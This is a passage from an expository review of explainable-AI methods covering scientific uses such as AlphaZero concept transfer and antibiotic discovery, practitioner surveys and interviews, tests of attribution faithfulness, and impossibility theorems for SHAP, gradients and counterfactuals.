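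Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from the graph, then kept the roughly 1% of nodes with the largest gradients. Each connection in the graph corresponds to a swap of two items. Swaps involving the first or last position were surprisingly common among the selected nodes, although the network's input did not identify the swaps. This led the mathematicians to split each graph into two parts and prove a formula that gives the polynomial from those parts. Davis points out that the theorem guarantees a suitable split exists but gives no way to find it. Davies and colleagues conjectured that every split of this type works, and found no exception in about three million graphs from the smaller cases.

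### A structural class of antibiotics

Chemists can't rely on proof, so they need experiments. Wong and colleagues (2024) searched for antibiotics with graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. According to *Addressing antimicrobial resistance*, they trained the networks on data showing whether each of 39,312 compounds stopped bacteria and whether it harmed human cells. They then predicted both properties for 12,076,365 other compounds and tested the most promising ones in the laboratory, with successful results.

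The networks' scores were enough to rank the compounds, but the explanation method also identified the chemical substructures associated with the predicted activity. Unlike a score, which applies to one molecule, a substructure defines a whole family, so chemists can look for related compounds that work better or are less toxic. This is especially useful because, as *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* notes, only a small number of new antibiotics in the past 40 years have come from a new class.

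If a high-scoring compound kills bacteria in laboratory tests, the network's prediction was right, but the explanation could still be wrong, because a part of the molecule other than the substructure it identifies might be responsible. To confirm that the substructure matters, chemists would compare molecules that are alike except for that substructure. If activity disappears without it and returns with it, they have learned that they can change the activity by changing the substructure.

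### Teaching chess grandmasters

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people could learn.

Like TCAV, their method represents a concept as a direction in the values of one layer, but nobody has to supply examples of the concept. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They then searched for a direction that used as few of the layer's values as possible and along which the preferred line scored higher at every step.

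This produced many candidate concepts, so the researchers filtered them. For each concept, they first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version improved on new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because these were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.

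Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no verbal description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
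| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which tempted the opponent to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn advance weakened the enemy king, which let AlphaZero sacrifice its queen several moves later. On puzzles testing this concept, the grandmaster solved none of four before and two of four after.

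The grandmasters clearly did better the second time, but the reason is less clear. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If the concepts are treated as separate trials, the counts above imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than the paper suggests.

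The grandmaster study also had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. Their test with the weaker program did include a control, and training on concept positions helped the program more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. If some grandmasters also studied random positions, researchers could tell whether the others had learned the concepts.

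The link premise is easy to accept in chess and mathematics. The rules of chess define everything that can happen on the board, and AlphaZero's results show that its ideas work. The data on knots come from exact calculations. The premise is harder to accept for medical records and photographs, because they also reflect how people collected them.

### When the explanation traces the data

Sullivan mentions a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow is faithful to the network and useful to an engineer repairing it. Someone who read it as a discovery about wolves would be wrong. Nobody makes this mistake, because people know what wolves look like, but a scientist studying an unfamiliar disease may lack the knowledge to avoid a similar one.

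The network that predicts sexual orientation led to a more serious error. Wang and Kosinski trained it on photographs of white Americans from dating websites. When it compared five photographs of a gay person with five of a straight person, it told them apart 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Yet they also noted that many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which hormones before birth don't determine.

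So the researchers drew a conclusion about biology from an analysis that revealed something about the photographs. The network's high accuracy could not show whether the conclusion was right, because test photographs from the same websites follow the same conventions. A cue present in both the training and test data improves the score, as with the hospital tags that networks can pick up from X-rays.

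Deep Patient may have a similar weakness. It had unexpected difficulty predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of testing does not distinguish future diabetics from other patients. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. If so, a SHAP chart of its predictions could be accurate and still suggest the wrong causes of disease. Researchers could check these causes by running clinical trials or following patients over many years.

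### Why a hypothesis can survive a bad explanation

Explanations that are usually wrong can still be useful to scientists if experiments can test them. Suppose 1% of 20,000 genes affect a disease, and an attribution method selects 20 genes, of which four affect the disease and 16 (80%) do not. A laboratory that tests all 20 will discard the 16 and keep the four, whereas 20 genes chosen at random would include an average of only 0.2 genes that affect it. The method therefore makes the search 20 times more productive.

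If a bank's explanations were equally unreliable, 16 of every 20 refused applicants would get the wrong reasons, and the four correct explanations would not help them. Those 16 might spend years improving the wrong thing or fail to notice an error in their records. A scientist can drop a bad hypothesis and test the next, but an applicant has only her own case. She could test her explanation by following it and applying again, but she alone would bear the consequences if it was wrong.

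Scientists lose this advantage if their test isn't independent of the original data. If a suggested cause of diabetes only reflects doctors' testing habits, checking it against the same hospital's records would seem to confirm it. Bad explanations can also hide discoveries, because a laboratory will probably never test a gene that the method wrongly ranks last. Some tests also put people at risk. A doctor who changes a patient's treatment because of an untested pattern in Deep Patient is making a decision about that person, so the explanation has to meet the stricter standard.

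## What practitioners report when they use these methods

In surveys and interviews, many engineers and analysts who use explanation methods at work say they can't tell whether an explanation is any good and struggle to explain it to others. They often can't test a doubtful explanation with an experiment, as a scientist can. Most respondents in the main survey still found the methods helpful.

### A survey of 34 users

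Moshkovitz and colleagues asked people who had used post-hoc methods to describe a recent project, and let them choose more than one answer to each question. Of the 34 respondents, 24 worked at universities and six in industry, so the survey is better evidence about researchers than about companies.

Debugging or improving a model (18 people) was almost as common a goal as understanding data or increasing trust, but only three people mentioned complying with regulations. Twenty-one people intended their explanations for machine learning specialists, 17 for experts in another field and ten for non-experts.

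Twenty-four respondents used attributions, and together they named 16 methods. People mostly chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (18) or because it was popular (16). Ten said rigorous research supported it. Ease of use is a sensible reason to choose a method, but popularity doesn't show that the method suits the task.

To check whether their explanations were correct, 15 people compared them with expert knowledge, 13 ran sanity checks based on the subject, 12 used a quantitative measure and four ran a user study. Eight didn't check, and five of them assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations.

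Nine other people had used only readable models, and Moshkovitz and colleagues report their answers separately:

| Difficulty | Users of post-hoc methods (34 people) | Users of readable models only (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality | 15 | 3 |
| Understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 15 | 3 |
| Fitting the method into existing work or systems | 13 | 3 |
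| Lack of computing power or data | 10 | 0 |
| Choosing the method's settings | 9 | 3 |
| Choosing a method | 8 | 1 |
| Finding ready-made software | 4 | 0 |

The paper reports the two leading difficulties at 44.1% each, but that is 15 people out of 34, too few to justify the decimal place. Even if the respondents were a random sample of all users, the true share could plausibly be between about 29% and 61%. They were volunteers, so the uncertainty is even greater, and the gap between 15 and 13 people means very little. The second difficulty also combines two problems, because some people may have ticked it when they didn't understand the results themselves.

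Three of the nine people with readable models also didn't know how to check the quality of their explanations. Those explanations were faithful by construction, so the three may have been unsure whether they were clear or useful. Nine people are too few to settle this, but their answers suggest that even a perfectly faithful method would not make quality entirely easy to check.

When asked how far the methods had helped them reach their goals, 15 of the 34 practitioners answered "significantly", 11 "moderately", five "slightly" and one "not at all". The other two said the question didn't apply. Among the nine who used only readable models, seven answered "significantly" and two "moderately". Their higher ratings may reflect experience rather than the models, because all nine had worked in machine learning for at least three years, while nine of the other 25 practitioners had not.

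### What researchers publish

Practitioners can find many explanation methods in the research literature, but little help in choosing between them. Of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 77% mainly proposed a new method, while 11% included a user study and 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve.

According to the analysis, 56% of the papers contained experiments on faithfulness, but only 12 of the 34 survey respondents used any quantitative measure. Moshkovitz and colleagues think practitioners ignore these measures because nobody has shown that a good score makes an explanation more useful in real work.

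Researchers and users also focus on different methods. Attribution was the main topic of 18% of the papers, but 71% of the respondents used it.

These figures describe what the papers claim to do, not how well they do it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, sorted the papers by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about each one. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22. The share of user studies also varies by conference. It was about 20% in related papers from two 2025 conferences, one on computer vision and one on language processing. User studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which the analysis left out.

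### No shared idea of what an explanation is

A company must specify what an explanation method should do before it can build or buy one. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) watched eight practitioners at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck try to do this for a driver-assistance feature. The participants thought aloud as they collected, wrote down and checked requirements.

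Participants had no common understanding of what counts as an explanation, so their requirements were vague and sometimes conflicted. In brainstorming sessions they drifted towards performance and safety requirements, which they were used to specifying. The vagueness caused trouble at each later step. For example, nobody can test the requirement "the driver must understand the warning" until someone decides what the driver should be able to say or do after seeing it. When participants checked the finished requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help a user.

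The results are preliminary and come from one company, but interviews elsewhere found similar confusion. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten people from industry and five academics who work on explaining language-processing systems. Seven of the 15 treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as the same thing. The others distinguished them, usually by saying that interpretability concerns a model's inner workings and explainability concerns its outputs.

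Teams can define "explainability" differently without harm if each states its definition. A bank's developers may want an explanation that helps them find errors, while its branch staff may want one they can repeat to a customer. Problems arise when both ask for "explainability" and assume they mean the same thing.

### No accepted test of quality

Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees also found it hard to judge explanations. Some complained of having no standard measures, and others of having no benchmark for comparing the output of different methods. They also lacked correct explanations to check against, because explanations written by people are expensive to collect.

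Some interviewees proposed adding such human explanations to datasets. This would give everyone a common standard, but it would mainly measure plausibility, since a network can reach the same answer as a person for different reasons. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge, the most common check in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, has the same weakness. If a bone-age network relies on a hospital tag, a radiologist would accept a heatmap that highlights the bones and see one that correctly highlights the tag as a mistake.

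An expert's surprise is still useful if it leads someone to investigate. But a team may instead discard the surprising explanation and keep the familiar one.

### Explaining the explanation

*How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) covers 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. The most common problem, reported by ten of the 14, was communicating explanations of models to business teams, regulators or customers. Seven complained that there was no standard approach, so they had to start afresh on each project. The practitioners often used SHAP and LIME with technical colleagues but had no comparable method for end users.

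In *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025), a data scientist described a credit model their team had built at a bank. It used unusual information, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app or used cash machines. When the data scientist showed SHAP plots to the business team, "the business would not understand it". The business team was used to regression coefficients, which give one fixed number per feature for all customers. The data scientist therefore sorted the features by hand into those that raised the score, those that lowered it and those with a more complicated effect.

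This made the model easier to discuss but hid details. In the loan network, a higher income either helps or makes no difference, so "raises the score" is accurate. But a refused applicant couldn't learn from that phrase that a small pay rise would leave their score at zero.

Another interviewee in the finance study used language models to turn SHAP values into ordinary sentences. A third warned that someone has to keep checking such text by hand. If the language model adds a plausible reason that the SHAP values don't support, the explanation will be clear but will misrepresent them.

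*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Adde and colleagues, 2025) follows a team over 18 months as it developed a system to predict the risk of cerebral palsy in infants. The hospital's clinicians trusted the system when they could compare its predictions with their own assessments, and they did not need a detailed account of how it worked. The developers learned this by showing clinicians prototypes and watching how they used them. This is a single case, but it fits the evidence that explanations help most when people can check the answer against something they know.

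### Finding a place for explanations in daily work

Thirteen of Moshkovitz and colleagues' 34 respondents had difficulty fitting explanation methods into their work. A person may look at a SHAP chart and agree that a feature has too much influence, but they can't tell from the chart who should act on this or whether to change the data, the model or the decision rule. An expert who notices the problem may also lack the authority to retrain the network.

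Organisations may also have more urgent work than explaining their systems. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and the *Los Angeles Times*. Seven of the nine personalised some of the news they showed readers, but even these usually put everyday demands ahead of explanations. Some teams had nevertheless built visual tools that helped engineers and journalists discuss the recommendations.

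The stakes affect how much effort organisations put into explainability. Explainability was a main requirement in the projects of seven of the 15 people in Dhaini and colleagues' study, including projects in finance and medicine. Five treated it as an extra feature and three had not considered it. A poor news recommendation does a reader little harm, so a newsroom may reasonably put less effort into explaining it than a bank puts into explaining a refused loan.

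### Software that breaks

Many practical problems are much more mundane. In *Exploring the black box*, Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues (2025) analysed 999 questions about explanation methods on three Stack Exchange forums, where programmers ask each other for help. They grouped the questions with software, then classified a sample of almost 280 by hand.

About 38% of the questions involved troubleshooting, such as installation failures, error messages and a version of SHAP that didn't work with the TensorFlow machine learning library. Another 20% were about interpreting features or SHAP values, and 14% were about charts. Plot styling accounted for 8.7% of the questions, more than three times the share for fairness and bias (2.5%). By the researchers' measures, questions about explanation methods were harder to answer than other machine learning questions.

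Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees had similar trouble with unmaintained libraries. They also found it harder to get good explanations for languages other than English, because the underlying models have less training data.

Technical faults are probably overrepresented in the forum questions, because a programmer whose code crashes knows something is wrong and asks for help, while one who misreads a SHAP chart may never notice. A few questions did show uncertainty about what the numbers mean. One person, for example, asked how SHAP calculates its "base value".

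### Computing cost and speed

Exact SHAP values can take a lot of computing because the formula covers every set of features. The loan network has two features, so its explanation needed four scores. With 20 features, an explanation would need 2²⁰ scores, or about a million. If the network takes a thousandth of a second per score, that is about 17 minutes for one exact explanation. Programs can estimate the values from a sample of the sets, which is faster but less accurate.

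Whether 17 minutes is too long depends on the job. Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025. One said developers could start a calculation in the evening and read the results the next morning. Staff who use a system with customers need answers quickly. Another interviewee thought nobody would use a tool that took an hour.

The cost of explanations also depends on scale. One participant said that finding counterfactuals for a big model requires "a very expensive search", while another, whose bank used AI on a small scale, reported no major costs from explanations. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees found their usual methods impractical for large language models, which cost far more to run on each altered input.

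The finance professionals also ranked accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. Most treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system had to meet before they considered anything else. Cost and speed then limited what they could build, and ease of understanding affected whether colleagues would use it. Evite and colleagues used the rankings to start discussions and did not analyse them statistically. Most participants worked in Europe, where strict rules may make compliance seem more important than it does elsewhere.

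### Secrets and accuracy

Nine of the 14 practitioners in Habiba and Habib's study worried that explanations could compromise security or privacy. One gave the example of car insurance fraud. If an insurer explains exactly why it flagged a claim, a dishonest customer learns what to change next time, especially if the explanation is a counterfactual. But an honest customer needs the same information to contest a false accusation.

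The insurer could give a full explanation to an independent reviewer and a shorter one to the customer, much as European law handles trade secrets in credit scoring. The customer would then depend on the reviewer to spot the mistake.

Seven of the 14 practitioners also saw a trade-off between explainability and accuracy. One said, "we have to scale down to make it explainable." A team can lose accuracy when it replaces a network with a simpler model, but a post-hoc method such as SHAP leaves the network and its predictions unchanged. The interviews did not measure whether accuracy fell.

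Companies can still have strong reasons to prefer a complex model. The data scientist who had to translate SHAP plots said the bank's new credit model had expanded its credit card business by 40%. But two other participants in the finance study said European banking supervisors did not allow such models to make decisions. A bank they supervise may choose a readable model to get approval, even if another model predicts better.

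### What has persisted since 2019

Several of these complaints already appeared in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), which reports interviews with about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. About 20 of those people did not yet use explanation methods. Where organisations used these methods, engineers were the main audience and mostly wanted to debug models. Few organisations showed explanations to the people affected by a decision. Attribution was the most common method, and people generally judged explanations by whether experts agreed with them. Slow calculations and privacy risks made it harder to offer explanations to the public.

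Most of these findings still hold in the recent studies. Attribution is still the most common method, experts' opinions are the usual check, and practitioners worry about speed and privacy. Machine learning specialists are still the largest audience in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, although half the respondents also wrote for experts in other fields. None of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had deployed global methods. Ten of the 34 respondents in the newer survey used concept-based methods, some of which describe a whole class of outputs, but most of the 34 were academics, so this doesn't show that companies have started deploying global methods.

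Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and found that explaining a model often involves negotiation. The people who build, test and use a model compare their ideas of how it should behave, and may come to trust each other as well as the model. The bank's data scientist and the news organisations' visual tools show that this still happens. A chart can therefore be useful because it gets two departments talking, even if it describes the network poorly.

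### How much satisfaction proves

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use tools for understanding models. According to Hong and colleagues' summary, the data scientists often misused the tools and trusted the results too much. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite this study as a reason for caution about their own survey, since people can be enthusiastic about explanations they have misunderstood. They add that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part in the survey.

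Of the 34 respondents, 26 found the methods significantly or moderately helpful, but they may be too optimistic. Eight of the 34 had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and the published totals don't show how many of those eight were among the 26. Those who did check mostly relied on expert knowledge or sanity checks, which a plausible but false explanation can pass.

Dhaini and colleagues' results look much more negative. Of their 15 interviewees, 11 (73%) said current methods were not sufficient for their goals, which the researchers describe as low satisfaction. But the two studies asked different questions, and the answers are compatible. An engineer might find that LIME helped reveal a few suspicious words and still consider it insufficient for explaining a medical decision to a patient. Both samples are also small, and Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts to recruit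 their 15.

A satisfied user's opinion deserves more weight for some uses of an explanation than for others. If an engineer removes a feature because of a SHAP chart and the retrained network makes fewer errors on data from a new hospital, the improvement is real even if the chart was partly wrong. If the engineer instead shows the chart to doctors and reports that they now trust the network, neither the chart nor the network has been tested. The survey results don't show how helpful the methods were for each goal.

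## Whether an explanation is true of the network

Among the practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, the most common way to check an explanation was to compare it with expert knowledge. This tests whether the explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the network.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. For example, if a faulty loan network lowers the score when income rises, telling an applicant that their high income counted against them is faithful, even if it sounds wrong to a loan officer.

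*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determined the labels in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. Only the latter matter for faithfulness. Comparing explanation methods with each other doesn't establish whether they are faithful. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, calls this circular because it rewards methods for agreeing, even though they may all be wrong.

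### Deleting and inserting features

In a deletion test, researchers remove the features that an attribution ranks highest and measure how far the network's score falls. In an insertion test, they start from a blank or blurred input and restore the highest-ranked features first. A steep fall in the first test or a fast rise in the second supports the attribution.

A network usually can't run with a feature missing, so the researchers have to put something in its place, and their choice can change the result. Suppose the loan network gives a score of 0.5 to an applicant with an income of 0.9 and a repayment record of 0.6. If the researchers "delete" a feature by setting it to 0, deleting either one lowers the score to 0, so the two seem equally important. If they instead set the feature to an average value of 0.5, deleting income lowers the score by 0.4 and deleting the repayment record lowers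 it by only 0.1.

Deletion can also create inputs unlike any in training. A photograph with grey squares over a bird's head may get a low score for "bird" because the network has never seen grey squares, even if the head didn't matter. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two attempts to fix this. A test called ROAR retrains the network on data without the deleted features, so that it is used to the gaps. But the shape of a gap can reveal the answer, as a bird-shaped hole would. A later test, ROAD, therefore fills the gaps with estimated values instead of retraining.

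ROAR also does not measure the faithfulness of one person's explanation, because it tests a new network and Katakam's version uses a single ranking of features averaged over everyone in the data. In Katakam's comparison of five attribution methods, ROAR scores ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401 on income data and from 0.374 to 0.383 on credit card data, so the test barely distinguished the methods.

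A heatmap can have an excellent insertion score and still misrepresent how the network made its prediction. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, wrote a program that searches directly for the ranking of pixels with the best insertion score. It scored higher than every other method, but its heatmaps were fragmented and noisy. For each image, the researchers then found the internal feature detectors that had supported the original prediction, switched them off and repeated the test. On two image networks, about 79% to 82% of the insertion score remained, so the restored pixels were producing the right label largely through a different route in the network. Zhang and McMillan conclude that a faithful attribution must identify pixels that control the output through the computation the network used on the original image.

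### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simpler check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmap at each stage. If a heatmap stays the same when the network has lost everything it learned, it can't be explaining what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

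Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which builds a heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the computation, failed. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without training. An outline of a bird seems a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so people can't judge faithfulness by looking at a heatmap.

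However, a heatmap can pass the randomisation test just by changing a lot. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that heatmaps of pure noise score very well, because two random patterns have almost nothing in common. The paper also shows that a faithful heatmap should sometimes stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the upper layers can make the network respond to it. When Binder and colleagues tested the methods by covering parts of the image instead, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient.

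The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed. A heatmap that doesn't depend on the weights is still suspect, but the test is a poor way to rank methods.

### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also test an explanation method on a network where they already know the right answer. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small networks with weights chosen by hand, so the correct attributions follow from the design. The loan network could be used the same way. The correct attributions still depend on the baseline, though, and a method that works on a tiny hand-built network may fail on a large trained one.

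Another option is to plant a cue in the training data, like the hospital tags that researchers added to hand X-rays. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block, with one colour per class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images and trained a separate network at each level. It also measured how much more each network relied on the block than on the real content of the images. This check is essential because a network may not use a planted cue, and a faithful explanation would then leave it out.

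Katakam generated tables of data with 20 features, of which 14 or 15 were pure noise, and trained networks on them. The results below are the average share of each attribution that went to the noise features.

| Method | Simple linear rule | Nonlinear rule | Rule with interacting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |
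| Equal share for every feature | 75% | 75% | 70% |

On the two harder tasks, SHAP gave 41% to 50% of its attribution to noise features, which had nothing to do with the labels. The networks may have used these features to memorise the random errors Katakam had added to the labels, since they still fitted all their training data on these tasks. If so, a faithful attribution should give the noise features some weight. Katakam counted only correct predictions, which reduces the effect of any memorisation on these figures but doesn't remove it.

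*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) notes that a faithfulness score near zero could mean either that the explanations are wrong or that the test can't detect correct ones. To find out which, the researchers took sentences with exactly one positive or negative word and deleted that word. They knew which way the model's output should move, so they could check whether their test detected a real cause.

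### When the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues show that three standard measures of faithfulness can each rank a different explanation of the same output highest. Their example is a model with four features that gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing only the first feature lowers the score by 12, and removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively.

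The first measure, infidelity, is the average squared difference between each feature's attribution and the drop in score when that feature is removed. Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the two highest-ranked features remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are removed.

| Attribution to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
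|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first attribution perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But its top two features alone give a score of only 1, so it does worst on sufficiency.

Shanklin and colleagues designed this example to prove that such conflicts are possible, so it doesn't show how common they are. There is some evidence that they occur in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites experiments in which several popular measures correlated only weakly, and one measure's highest-ranked method was often another's lowest.

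The researchers also rewrote eight published measures in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to try, which response supports the explanation and how to combine the results. They argue that the measures disagree because people can read an attribution as several different claims. "Income: 12" might mean that removing income would lower the output by 12 points, that income matters more than any other feature, or that income belongs to a small group of features that are enough to produce the result. People have to decide which of these the explanation means before they can test whether it is true.

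This choice can affect what a refused borrower learns. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to someone's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A late payment adds 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, giving 2 to each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payment and the recent applications. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the borrower no reason to check it.

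Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither appears important. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a single best measure. They want whoever evaluates an explanation to justify their choice of measure based on how the explanation will be used.

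### What an explanation rules out

A reader can learn nothing new about the network from a completely faithful explanation, such as one that only repeats the prediction. Günther and colleagues therefore study how much someone can learn from a completely correct explanation.

They start with F, the set of all functions that the user thinks the model might be. The user then learns the model's output f(x₀) for one input x₀, followed by an explanation of it. Each step can shrink the set:

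- F_predict contains the functions in F that give the same output at x₀.
- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict for which the explanation is also correct.

Now take a random sample S of other inputs and list every pattern of outputs that the functions in each set could produce on it. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, F_explain allows fewer patterns than F_predict:

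P(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

Here F_explain|S means the patterns that F_explain allows on S. If both sets allow the same patterns on practically every sample of any size, the explanation rules out nothing about the model's behaviour on those inputs.

To see how this can happen with a gradient, imagine a graph of loan scores against income. An applicant with an income of 0.5 has a score of 0.4, and the gradient there is 2, so the applicant might expect a slightly higher income to bring a higher score. But the score at an income of 0.51 could be 0.1, with the curve turning down immediately after 0.5. A smooth curve can pass through as many other points as we choose and still have a slope of 2 at 0.5, because we can bend it in a tiny region around 0.5.

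Limiting the steepness of the curve isn't enough to prevent this. If the slope must stay between −3 and 3, the score at an income of 0.6 can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7, whether or not we know the gradient at 0.5. Limiting the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes, does prevent it. If the slope can change by at most 1 per unit of income, it must stay between 1.9 and 2.1 for incomes from 0.5 to 0.6, so the applicant can use the gradient at 0.5 to work out that the score at 0.6 is between 0.595 and 0.605.

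### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods, mostly using decision trees:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth, and all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
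| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth, and all continuous functions |

The result holds for SHAP even though SHAP uses outputs far from the applicant's own data. The version studied here depends only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. For someone with an income of 0.3 and a repayment record of 0.5, those are inputs with an income of exactly 0.3 or a record of exactly 0.5. A deep enough tree can treat an income of 0.3001 completely differently.

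The nearest counterfactual is more informative because it describes a whole region. In the loan example, it was about 0.28 away from the refused applicant, so the network must refuse everyone closer than that. A counterfactual that isn't guaranteed to be the nearest reveals the decision at only one other point. Collecting more explanations doesn't help in the uninformative cases, because the results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, if the rules don't overlap).

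These theorems concern what a user can rule out with certainty, which is a strict standard. Suppose an anchor has a precision of 95%. A complex enough tree could make every applicant in a given sample an exception to the rule, so the anchor counts as uninformative. But about 95 of 100 randomly chosen applicants who satisfy the rule should get the same decision, which is useful to know. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to future research.

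Their framework also covers only tabular data, and the SHAP and anchor theorems are about trees, so these theorems don't directly apply to neural networks. An explanation can also be "informative" without being useful, because it qualifies even if it narrows down the model's behaviour only in a tiny region.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result that does apply to neural networks. The result covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

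Even in a model with one feature, a complete attribution method doesn't show whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the score. Suppose the only feature is income, and the score is 0.2 at a baseline income of 0 and 0.5 at the applicant's income of 0.5. Any complete method must attribute 0.3 to income, whether the score has risen steadily and is still rising at the applicant's income, or has peaked at a score of 0.8 and is now falling. A higher income would help the applicant in the first case and hurt them in the second.

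Now suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant. Let a be their worst success rate on models where it rises, and b their worst on models where it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the region of interest and that the set of possible models is rich enough, as it is for reasonably large networks.

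Worst cases may be rare, so the researchers also calculated an average for a simple family of curves. For suitable baselines, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time.

They show that a user can reliably tell from the gradient whether the output is sensitive to very small changes in a feature. This is compatible with Günther and colleagues' theorem, because the user can't tell from the gradient how small the changes have to be.

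### Whether real networks are simple enough

One reply to these theorems is that training on real data may lead networks to fairly smooth functions, without the sudden turns that the proofs rely on. The theorems don't exclude this, but anyone who relies on it needs evidence that the network in question is smooth.

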